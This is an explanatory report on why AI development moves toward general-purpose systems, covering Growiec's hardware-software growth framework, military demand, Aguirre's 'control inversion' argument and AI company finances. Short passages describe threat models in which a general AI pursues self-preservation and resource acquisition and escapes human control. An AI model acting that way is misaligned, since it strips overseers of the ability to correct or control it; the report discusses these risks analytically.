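# Why AI development moves toward general-purpose systems, and whether software or hardware limits growth

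## What do "general-purpose", "software" and "hardware" mean here?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can write a separate program for each job, such as a spam filter or a chess engine, or they can build one system that handles many jobs. The leading companies have chosen the single system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run such systems. One proposed economic explanation for this choice is that people want control over their surroundings and a versatile system gives them more of it. Another is that the rewards for building one are very large.

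A separate economic question is which input limits growth. Making anything takes machines, buildings and energy, as well as someone or something to decide what the machines should do. Adding machines achieves little if decisions are scarce, and the reverse is also true. AI researchers have a similar dispute about whether progress is limited by algorithms or by chips.

Both questions involve the claim that human thinking has been the scarce input throughout the computer age, so a system able to replace all of it would be worth more than any collection of tools that each replace a part. Judging this claim requires evidence and also clear definitions, especially of "software", which writers on this subject use to mean very different things.

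### General-purpose AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, rather than specialising in a single function or domain. Chatbots, image generators and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer all qualify. The report also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. A chemist might well call AlphaFold 3 a narrow tool, since generality is a matter of degree and people draw the line in different places.

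The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI *models* from general-purpose AI *systems*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different applications. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. For example, a company's chatbot is a system built around a trained network, which is the model.

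Developers also build the two kinds of AI differently, which affects what each new task costs. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how a narrow system is usually made. The developer picks a task, collects inputs with the correct answers, and trains a program to reproduce those answers. A new task usually means starting again. For a general-purpose language model, the developer hides words in a large amount of text and trains the model to fill them in. To do this, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. A company with a new task can adjust the existing model or just give it different instructions. The first task is therefore very expensive and later ones can be cheap, whereas with narrow systems the developer usually has to pay for data and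 training each time.

The number of tasks a system performs depends on how finely its use is described, as *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out. A system looks broad if its use is described as "social media", though by that standard an encryption routine is broader still. The same system looks narrow if its use is described as "next-token prediction", which means guessing the next fragment of text. The paper reluctantly settles on counting the tasks that outside users can ask of a system. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) adds the lack of a fixed purpose as a criterion, and warns that loose wording in an early EU proposal might have covered even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

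In this report, a general-purpose AI system is a single system that can do many different kinds of task, regardless of how much it earns. Revenue is a poor measure of generality. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* points out that if earning hundreds of billions of dollars made a system "general", then Aladdin, the trading algorithm of the investment company BlackRock, should probably count as more general than language models. Defining generality by revenue would also make it circular to ask whether generality is profitable.

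### General-purpose technologies

Economists use the similar phrase *general-purpose technology* differently, to mean an invention that spreads across many sectors and keeps changing them. Electricity is the usual example. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) gives three conditions for such a technology, which are wide adoption, many follow-on innovations, and continual improvement in the core technology. It contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to work in, but the gains stopped growing once everyone had it. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, let factory owners abandon the belts that had carried power from a central engine and lay out their buildings in new ways. The paper also lists writing, the steam engine and the computer as past general-purpose technologies.

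"General-purpose technology" describes an invention's role in the economy, while "general-purpose AI system" describes what a single product can do. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, even though many electrical appliances do only one job. Similarly, thousands of narrow AI tools used in banks, hospitals and farms could together amount to a general-purpose technology, even if none of them were a general-purpose system. Economists were asking whether machine learning qualified as a general-purpose technology before generative AI arrived, and Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI does. Their conclusion is relevant to how far AI may spread, but it doesn't explain why developers put so many abilities into one system.

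(Economists shorten the phrase to "GPT". In the names of OpenAI's models the same letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", so the abbreviation is best avoided.)

### Two senses of "software" and "hardware"

AI researchers use "hardware" and "software" narrowly. Hardware means chips, and progress in hardware means that a dollar buys more calculations. Software means the methods that turn those calculations into a capable system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes software in terms of *algorithmic efficiency*, the performance a developer gets from each calculation. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, defines software a little more broadly, to include training algorithms, improvements that developers make after the main training run, better ways of using chips while the model is answering,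 and synthetic data. Researchers also use the word *compute*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can refer to the chips themselves or to the number of calculations they perform, and it covers both here.

The broad sense comes from Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics. Growiec (2022), in *Hardware and Software*, a chapter of the book *Accelerating Economic Growth*, starts from the observation that producing anything requires a physical action and a set of instructions for it. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, a working paper with the same main title, turn this into a formula:

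$$\text{Output} = F(X, S) = F(L + K,\; H + \Psi)$$

Hardware, $X$, here means everything that performs physical action. It consists of human physical labour $L$ plus physical capital $K$, which includes machines, buildings and computers. Software, $S$, means everything that supplies instructions. It consists of human cognitive work $H$ plus digital software $\Psi$, which includes AI. This division differs from the familiar economic one between workers and capital, because a person does both physical and cognitive work, and a computer is a physical machine that runs code.

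The plus signs carry an assumption. Within a single task, a person and a machine can stand in for each other: a box moves just as far whether a porter or a conveyor belt moves it. No quantity of instructions, however, will lift a box without something to do the lifting. (The plus sign inside software becomes doubtful when a job contains a step that only a person can do.)

A warehouse with workers, forklifts and a scheduling program shows where things fall.

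| In the warehouse | Broad sense (Growiec) | Narrow sense (AI research) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' muscles, lifting boxes | Hardware | Neither |
| Workers' judgement about where a pallet should go | Software | Neither |
| Forklifts | Hardware | Neither |
| The scheduling program | Software | Software |
| The computer that runs the program | Hardware | Hardware |

Growiec and colleagues call it *mechanization* when the owner buys forklifts so that fewer people carry boxes, and *automation* when the scheduling program takes over shift planning from a manager. A forklift driver still supplies software in the broad sense, since someone has to decide where the forklift goes.

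Suppose someone says that software is the bottleneck in this warehouse. Growiec would take this to mean that there is too little planning and know-how, from people and programs together. An AI researcher would take it to mean that the scheduling algorithm is the problem. Both interpretations could be true. It could also be true that software limits the economy while hardware limits AI. Later sections therefore always specify which sense applies.

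Under the broad definitions, new knowledge always counts as software, even knowledge of how to make better machines. The design of a chip is therefore software, while the finished chip is hardware. A faster chip counts as *more* hardware, because somebody has to build it before it can do anything. Growiec and colleagues also leave out raw materials, energy resources and data, assuming they are cheap and plentiful enough never to run short. They call this a simplification, and it is a large one for anyone who wants to know whether electricity is limiting AI.

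Growiec and colleagues describe software as "disembodied", and a reader of *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec's summary for the web forum LessWrong, objected to the word. Software always has some physical form, the reader argued; what makes it special is that a different physical form could produce the same result. The formulas in the working paper fit this correction quite well. Growiec and colleagues break the two parts of software down as

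$$H = A h N \qquad\qquad \Psi = A \psi \chi K$$

Human cognitive work is technological knowledge $A$ times average skill $h$ times the number of workers $N$. Digital software is the same knowledge times algorithmic skill $\psi$ times the stock of compute $\chi K$. Algorithmic skill is the closest of these terms to what AI researchers call software. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so it can run on every available computer. Compute therefore enters the framework twice, as hardware and as the limit on how much digital software can run.

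### Bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

A *bottleneck*, or binding constraint, is an input so scarce that adding more of the others does little for output. How much it limits output depends on how well the other inputs can replace it, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by raising their ratio of machines to workers by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5, and if they raise it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

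The standard formula for working with this number is the constant-elasticity production function. With two inputs of equal weight it reads

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}S^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Start with both inputs at 1, so that output $Y$ is also 1. Then multiply $S$ by ten and leave $X$ alone.

With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula simplifies to $Y = 2/(1/X + 1/S)$. If $X$ stays at 1 and $S$ rises from 1 to 10, output rises from 1 to 2/1.1, or about 1.8, so a tenfold increase in one input less than doubles output. Raising $S$ further can't double it either, because as $1/S$ shrinks towards zero, output approaches 2 but never reaches it.

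With an elasticity of 2, $\rho$ is ½ and the formula becomes $Y = \left((\sqrt{X} + \sqrt{S})/2\right)^2$. Output rises to about 4.3 and can keep rising as long as $S$ does.

| Elasticity | Output when one input rises tenfold | Output when it rises a hundredfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling's height varies enormously. At 0.9 it is 512, which is too high to matter for most practical purposes. Showing that two inputs are complements therefore establishes that a limit exists, but not that it is close.

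The same arithmetic indicates which input to invest in next. With an elasticity of 0.5 and $S$ already at 10, doubling $S$ again raises output from 1.8 to 1.9, while doubling the scarce input $X$ raises it to 3.3. If each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output, the scarce input receives about 91% of all income in this example, although the economy has ten times as much of the other. With an elasticity of 2, the plentiful input instead receives about 76%.

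Growiec and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software, in the broad sense, is below 1, though they consider the exact figure an open question. Under this assumption, output hits a finite ceiling unless both inputs keep growing.

### Why the limit on growth matters for generality

The bottleneck argument also applies within software in the broad sense. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework to study scenarios for advanced AI, holds that human cognitive work and digital software are complements for as long as people remain necessary for some of the work. Human thinking then limits output however good the programs become. In the earlier example, programs are the input that grows a hundredfold and people are the input stuck at 1. Another narrow tool only adds to the input that is already plentiful. A system that could do everything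 people do in production would remove the limit, because machines could then replace the scarce input. This gives developers a reason to aim for breadth whether or not a general system is better at any particular task.

This reason depends on its premise being true. If machines, chips or power stations are the scarce input, even a system that could do all human thinking would add little until somebody built more of them, and much of the reward would go to whoever owned the chips and power stations. Growiec and colleagues expect compute to become the bottleneck once automation is nearly complete. The reward for generality therefore depends on which input is scarce now, how soon another becomes scarce instead, and how far the elasticity is below 1. The argument from control depends less on these factors, because a company or government might want a versatile system for the power it brings even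 if the gain in output is small.

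## Does the wish for control push people to build multi-purpose AI?

Growiec, the economist behind the hardware and software framework, also gives the most detailed version of the argument from control. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom argued in 2014 that almost any final goal would lead an advanced AI to pursue the same few intermediate goals, because they help with nearly everything. *Enter Local Control* (Growiec, 2022) applies the thesis to living things, particularly people.

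### Growiec's argument

Someone who wants to compose symphonies and someone who wants to run a hospital both need to stay alive, and both need money and materials. They will also get further if they waste less and invent better methods. Growiec lists these shared goals as self-preservation, resource acquisition, efficiency and creativity, and calls the pursuit of all four *local control maximization*.

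Other species pursue the same goals with much less success. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) dates the difference to about 70,000 years ago, when human knowledge began to build up from one generation to the next. Before that, anything an animal learned was eventually lost unless it entered the species' genes. Once inventions could accumulate, people changed their surroundings far faster than evolution could respond.

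Growiec sees AI as a continuation of this process. People build ever more powerful systems in their quest for local control, and the systems that cover the most tasks would bring the most change. AlphaZero plays board games better than any human but does too little else to transform an economy, while a system able to do every essential task could transform one. Whoever deployed such a system first would gain sales and, by setting its objectives, could also impose their own preferences on everyone's future.

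Growiec means this as a warning, because an AI with its own objectives would have the same four intermediate goals as people. In *The Force Unleashed* (2022), Growiec writes that a general AI could escape human control, just as humans, a product of evolution, escaped evolution's control.

The wish for control doesn't fully explain why developers chose general systems. People have always wanted control, but general-purpose AI systems are only a few years old. A constant motive can't explain a recent change unless something else changed too, and the obvious candidate is that such systems became possible to build. The same motive could explain ploughs, locks and spreadsheets, which extend control but each do one job. Also, companies, investors and governments fund AI, not humanity as a whole, and Growiec himself remarks that developers choose tasks that are profitable for the AI company.

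### What states and companies want

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, thinks companies and governments are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly because they want power (*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, 2025). AGI usually means AI as good as people at nearly all cognitive work. In public, companies talk about productivity and profit, and governments about science and growth. Aguirre says military and intelligence leaders expect AGI to change warfare as much as nuclear weapons did, and fear that the first country to have it will gain a lead nobody can close.

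Much of this is inference about what people say in private, but the public record from the United States shows strong military demand for general-purpose systems. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon awarded up to $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in pursuit of the government's July 2025 AI plan. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force in a memo quoted in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok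 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In November it renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", though Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) notes that the office's mission stayed the same.

The Pentagon has also brought general models into classified work. It announced agreements with seven technology companies on 1 May 2026, according to *ΗΠΑ* (2026) in the Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the aim was to keep an "unfair advantage" and achieve "absolute decision superiority" (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*).

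Fear of a rival is just as visible. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes a March 2026 US intelligence assessment that China aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. A commission that advises the US Congress on China had earlier recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Aguirre found surprisingly little justification for the idea in the commission's report.

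This shows that a state will buy general systems once they exist, but not that states caused companies to build them. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT were commercial products before they reached the portal, so military demand can help explain why the work continues but not how it began.

Staff also use the portal for more ordinary work than the speeches suggest. BGR reports that users praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, though some doubted it could do much more. Officials called it a do-it-all tool. Much of the appeal is probably convenience, since a clerk who can describe a task in plain English doesn't have to find, buy and learn a separate program for it. That's a modest kind of control, but more than a million people who want it are a large market.

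The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about another kind of control, the buyer's control over the system. Anthropic's Claude models had been among the few available for classified work. In early 2026 the company turned down a contract on the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. The replacements included Nvidia and Reflection AI, which work on open models that a customer can inspect and modify. Growiec's point about who sets the objectives therefore already matters in practice. For now the developer, the customer and the courts all have some say, and being first to deploy a system brings much less control than it would if the system could do everything.

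### One general system or many narrow ones?

Even a government that cared only about control would not necessarily want a *general* system. According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, a controller needs roughly at least as many different responses as the thing it controls has ways of varying. A thermostat that can only switch on the heating, for example, is useless in a heatwave. Anyone who wants control over a complicated world therefore needs a wide range of abilities, but the law gives no reason to choose between one system with five hundred abilities and five hundred systems with one each.

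A single general system does have some practical advantages. It may cope with a problem that nobody foresaw, whereas nobody could have bought a narrow tool for that problem in advance. With a large collection of tools, a person also has to decide which one to use and carry results from one to the next, which is itself cognitive work.

A collection of narrow tools has other advantages. An organisation can test a narrow tool more thoroughly, because there are fewer things it might do. If one tool fails, the others still work. Depending on a single supplier is also a risk, and one defense official complained to reporters that GenAI.mil consisted of "stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The Pentagon has bought general models from several companies rather than relying on one system. Armed forces also seek advantage through systems other than general models. According to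 the Cipher Brief, the same intelligence assessment describes China deploying autonomous drone programmes and building drone swarms into its military doctrine.

A system can also combine the two designs. Aguirre describes composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. No component comes close to AGI, but the whole system is highly capable and covers many tasks. If such systems work well, people who want a wide range of abilities can get them without a single general model.

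People who want control have good reason to want AI with many abilities, but only a weak reason to want them all in one model. Whether they choose one model or several probably depends more on cost and on whether general models perform better.

### Does delegation give control away?

Aguirre goes further, arguing that people who build AGI to gain power will end up with less of it. He defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of highly capable people. In his view, a tool gives its user power, but a system increasingly absorbs power as it gains all three properties, especially autonomy. In a later essay, "Control Inversion", which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 435*, Aguirre repeats the claim and concludes that the race to AGI is self-defeating.

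Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which every other employee works a hundred times faster than you do. Even if they were all loyal, you couldn't follow what they were doing. If they also advise you and keep being right, your job shrinks to approving their advice. The company may do very well, and you may get everything you asked for, but you no longer make the decisions. Aguirre applies Ashby's law here as well, arguing that a person has far too few possible responses to control a much faster and more complex system.

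His alternative is "Tool AI", meaning systems that stay clear of the combination of all three properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is extremely capable at one thing. Aguirre considers systems with two of the properties riskier but manageable with a lot of effort. To hold the line he proposes:

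- a legal cap on the computation behind any model's output, starting at $10^{27}$ operations in total and $10^{20}$ per second;
- strict liability, which makes developers answerable for harm even without proof of fault, for systems that combine all three properties;
- a national programme to build controllable and secure AI, with off-switches that engineers can mathematically prove will work.

Aguirre's proposal allows much more generality than the phrase "Tool AI" suggests. It permits general systems at human level, and more capable ones if they only answer questions. He objects to systems that combine generality with autonomy and superhuman ability. Most of the reasons for wanting a versatile assistant are compatible with his proposal.

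Aguirre admits that the boundary may be hard to maintain. Improving one property tends to improve the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Commercial and military buyers are also asking for autonomy. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon includes its Nemotron models, which it designed to support agents that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

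Competition is a more serious difficulty. Suppose two opposing commanders have equally good AI, and one reviews every decision while the other lets the system act. If the reviewer loses battles because reviewing is slow, the reviews will soon end, and then neither commander will really be in charge. Both would have kept more control if neither had delegated, but neither could hold back alone without risking defeat. Aguirre describes this pressure himself, as do Growiec's (2026) seminar slides, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. An industry executive makes a similar point in the Cipher Brief, saying that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and is willing to use them in real work.

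Competition may lead people to delegate even if Aguirre is right that they would lose control by doing so, which makes the situation bad. Aguirre thinks rivals could agree to stop, because advanced chips are scarce, expensive and countable, and because the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals once they understood that neither could win a nuclear war. Growiec (2024) doubts that a full stop would hold, given the economic incentives and the poor state of international cooperation. He prefers to slow development through regulation and spend more on safety research.

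### Human nature or particular institutions?

Some critics deny that a universal human drive is behind the race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that AGI is partly a story that benefits the people who tell it. If AGI always seems about to arrive, investors keep paying for data centres, governments have an excuse not to regulate, and each company can say that a competitor will build it anyway. The institute adds that US governments of both parties have backed the industry with money and executive power, so the momentum results from policy. Aguirre disagrees with the institute about how dangerous AGI is, but his observation that companies now use the rivalry with China to fend off regulation gives its argument some support.

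The institute also relied on doubts about whether current methods could lead to AGI, and rapid progress since 2025 has weakened that part of its case. The claim about who benefits from the story doesn't depend on those doubts.

Economists who oppose the pursuit of endless growth blame the economic system. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point to competition for profit, data and market dominance, and to "effective accelerationism", a Silicon Valley movement that favours fast, unrestricted technological development. They would replace maximising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They also want AI companies to become non-profit or publicly owned, and prefer specialised tools to autonomous agents. CASSE, a group that advocates a steady-state economy,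 argues in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that companies want AGI, even though narrow AI already brings large benefits, because they want to replace workers and because countries are in an arms race.

Growiec's theory doesn't fully account for satisficing, which means stopping when you have enough. Nearly everyone needs *some* resources and security, but it doesn't follow that everyone wants as much as possible, and many people don't. Organisations find it harder to stop when they have aggressive competitors, and whether they have them depends on laws, markets and treaties, as the critics say.

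The historical evidence is mixed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI in general. The AI Now Institute cites the programme's failure as a warning. But the motives the institute lists, military advantage and fear of a foreign rival (Japan, at the time), are much the same as today's. They predate both the term "AGI" and the companies that now promote it, so recent marketing can't have created them. However, the 1980s case and today's both come from one country with a large military budget, so they can't show that these motives are universal.

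Changing who owns the companies might not be enough either. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and already discussed human-level AI in its founding announcement. This ambition came before the profits, although the later race to build ever larger systems took far more money than a charity could easily raise.

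## How large are the rewards, and why would they favour generality?

Investors supply that money because they expect a very large payoff. In the 2024 paper that describes AI as part of humanity's quest for control, Growiec also gives a purely commercial argument for general systems. The argument starts from the claim that digital technologies have increasing returns to scale, so a company's costs grow more slowly than its output.

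Growiec doesn't explain why, but the usual reason is that software is expensive to develop and almost free to copy. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model that then costs $1 per task to run. If the company sells a billion tasks, its average cost is $11 per task. If it sells 100 billion, the average falls to $1.10. A rival that spends the same amount on an equally good model but sells a tenth as many tasks has an average cost of $2, so the larger company could charge $1.50 and make a profit, while the rival would lose money at that price.

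Growiec concludes that such markets tend to end up with one or very few winners. He cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues on "superstar" firms, and notes that a few very large firms already dominate software. He expects each winner to become a natural monopoly, a firm that can serve its market more cheaply than several firms could, and then to keep out newcomers.

Generality makes the prize bigger, because a system that could do every essential task would compete for customers across the whole economy.

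A big market doesn't by itself favour a single system, though. A company could reach the same customers with a hundred narrow tools. The choice depends on whether one general system costs less to develop than all those tools together. If the general system costs $10 billion and each narrow tool costs $500 million, the company saves $40 billion by building the general one. If each tool costs only $50 million, the narrow tools are $5 billion cheaper. Growiec's argument therefore works only if the market is large and general systems are either cheaper than the narrow tools they replace or better at the same tasks.

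### How big is the prize?

The total pay of the world's workers gives a rough idea of what a system that replaces human work could earn. World GDP was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Labour's share of GDP includes employees' wages and benefits and what self-employed people earn from their own work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). The share has long been falling, according to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024). If it is about half, world labour income is roughly $59 trillion a year.

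Anthropic uses a different measure, the "economic value" of the work done by the world's knowledge workers. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it put this at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That would be two-thirds of all labour income, which seems high unless "economic value" includes more than pay.

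| Share captured as revenue | Of all labour income ($59 trillion) | Of Anthropic's figure ($40 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $590 billion a year | $400 billion a year |
| 10% | $5.9 trillion a year | $4 trillion a year |

How much AI's makers earn depends on what they charge as well as how much work AI does. If AI did a tenth of all work at a tenth of the human wage, its makers would take in 1% of labour income, or $590 billion. To earn 10% of labour income, or $5.9 trillion, at that price, AI would have to do as much work as everyone in the world does now. These figures only give an idea of the scale, because wages would also change as AI did more work.

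Even a tiny share of world labour income would be a lot of money. Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over $30 trillion in potential*, and that is only about a third of 1% of world labour income. A company that sells a narrow tool to radiologists, for example, can't make this kind of pitch to investors, because the number of radiologists limits its sales.

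### What do AI companies earn now?

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing.

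OpenAI is smaller and loses far more money. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. At the end of November its annualised revenue, which projects a full year's sales from recent ones, was $50 billion. This was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

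Together, the two companies' third-quarter sales come to about $108 billion a year, or a little under 0.2% of world labour income.

Google's AI income is harder to isolate, because the company sells AI through its cloud service and also builds it into search and other products. Its cloud business had a backlog of $460 billion in signed contracts in early 2026, but that covers several years and includes services other than AI. Microsoft reported annualised AI income of $37 billion at about the same time. Both figures appear in the appendix to a paper that tries to work out what this spending is expected to earn.

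### What does the spending imply?

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending by the five firms |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
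| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US GDP, well above telecoms investment's peak of about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from investment to productivity, whereas economists usually predict investment from productivity. They assume that the firms aren't wasting their money and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending. In their model, a firm keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth just covers its costs. Investors want a 15% return, and a quarter of the equipment's value wears out or goes out of date each year, so each dollar of equipment has to bring in 40 cents a year.

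Before the boom, they assume, the firms were only replacing old equipment. If $155 billion a year replaced a quarter of the stock, the whole stock was worth $620 billion. The model also implies that when AI becomes more productive, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in the same proportion. The firms' spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which has to pay for the larger stock and for replacements in the meantime. The productivity increase that justifies this is

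$$\frac{2452/620 + 0.75}{1.75} \approx 2.7$$

so AI-sector productivity must have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The equipment worth owning rises to $1,669 billion. At 40 cents per dollar, it has to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation, of which about $420 billion comes from the equipment added since the boom began.

Anthropic and OpenAI together currently have *revenue* of about $108 billion a year, and both made operating losses last quarter. The comparison with the five firms' spending isn't exact, because those firms also use AI to sell advertising and run their own products, and some of the spending goes on things like Amazon's warehouses. But it does show that the firms are building for a market much larger than today's.

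The result doesn't depend too heavily on the exact inputs. None of the firms has issued formal guidance for 2027, and that year's estimate makes up 44% of the total. But if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the factor would still be about 2.4. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 if they assume equipment lasts longer.

The assumption that the firms are right about AI matters far more. The method can only infer what managers believe about AI, as the paper acknowledges, and managers have been wrong before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need.

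The spending on AI data centres is good evidence that large companies expect AI to be profitable. It is little evidence that they expect most of the money to come from general systems, because a data centre full of AI chips can run a chatbot or a thousand narrow models.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became less confident in early October 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue turned out to be about $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion reported in September, and shares in Nvidia, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave fell, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the higher figure had included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026)).

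OpenAI later cut back its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, from the roughly $1.4 trillion under discussion in October. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's investors had grown more concerned about its finances when stock market investors were already nervous about AI. OpenAI's missed target then contributed to another sell-off on 4 December, when South Korea's main index dropped 5.2% and Japan's 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

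Investors still have some confidence in AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. Its shares fell below the listing price at one point but were 45% above it on 3 December. OpenAI's trouble came largely from a disappointing model, GPT-6.2, rather than from a lack of demand for AI.

Chip makers could suffer even if AI is as productive as the spending implies. In Wachter and Wachter's most modest scenario, the 2.7-fold gain is real but no further jump follows. The firms then have about as much equipment as they need, and their yearly spending settles at $441 billion, less than half the estimate for 2027.

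### Does the winner take all?

So far, no company has won. Anthropic was ahead with business customers in June, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that its lead could be fleeting. OpenAI then released GPT-6 in September, and customers liked it. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart in which OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after that release, then fell to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, which makes it easy to switch between models, so they probably overstate how readily most companies switch, but natural monopolies don't usually lose about 40% of their share within a few months.

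Competition is also pushing prices down. OpenAI cut prices on some models to compete with cheaper alternatives and faces a growing number of Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading models. Customers who don't need the best model can wait a few months and pay much less, which limits what the leading companies can charge for all but their newest models.

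Serving each extra customer is also more expensive than it was with older software. A second copy of a spreadsheet program costs nothing, but an AI model uses chips and electricity every time it answers. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%, which means that about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue went on providing the service. Returns to scale are still increasing because the development cost is so large, but a company with twice the customers also needs a lot more computing.

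Some evidence does support Growiec. Very few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and customers who stay with Anthropic spend more and more. As of September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of those worth at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. This is what one would expect if a general system, once installed, spreads from one task to the next. (It is also what one would expect if programmers simply used it more for programming, and the figures don't separate the two.)

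The market looks more like a contest between a few large companies that keep overtaking each other than like a monopoly. Growiec's prediction is mainly about a future system that could do every essential task, including AI research. A company with such a system might use it to extend its lead, so today's changes of leader don't rule out a single winner later.

### Who keeps the value?

Suppose a person charges $100 for a task and an AI model can do it equally well at a cost of $5. Each time the model does the task, society saves $95. If only one company has such a model, it can charge $99 and keep nearly all of the saving. If two companies have one, each can win customers by charging a little less than the other. The price then falls towards $5, and the customers keep the saving.

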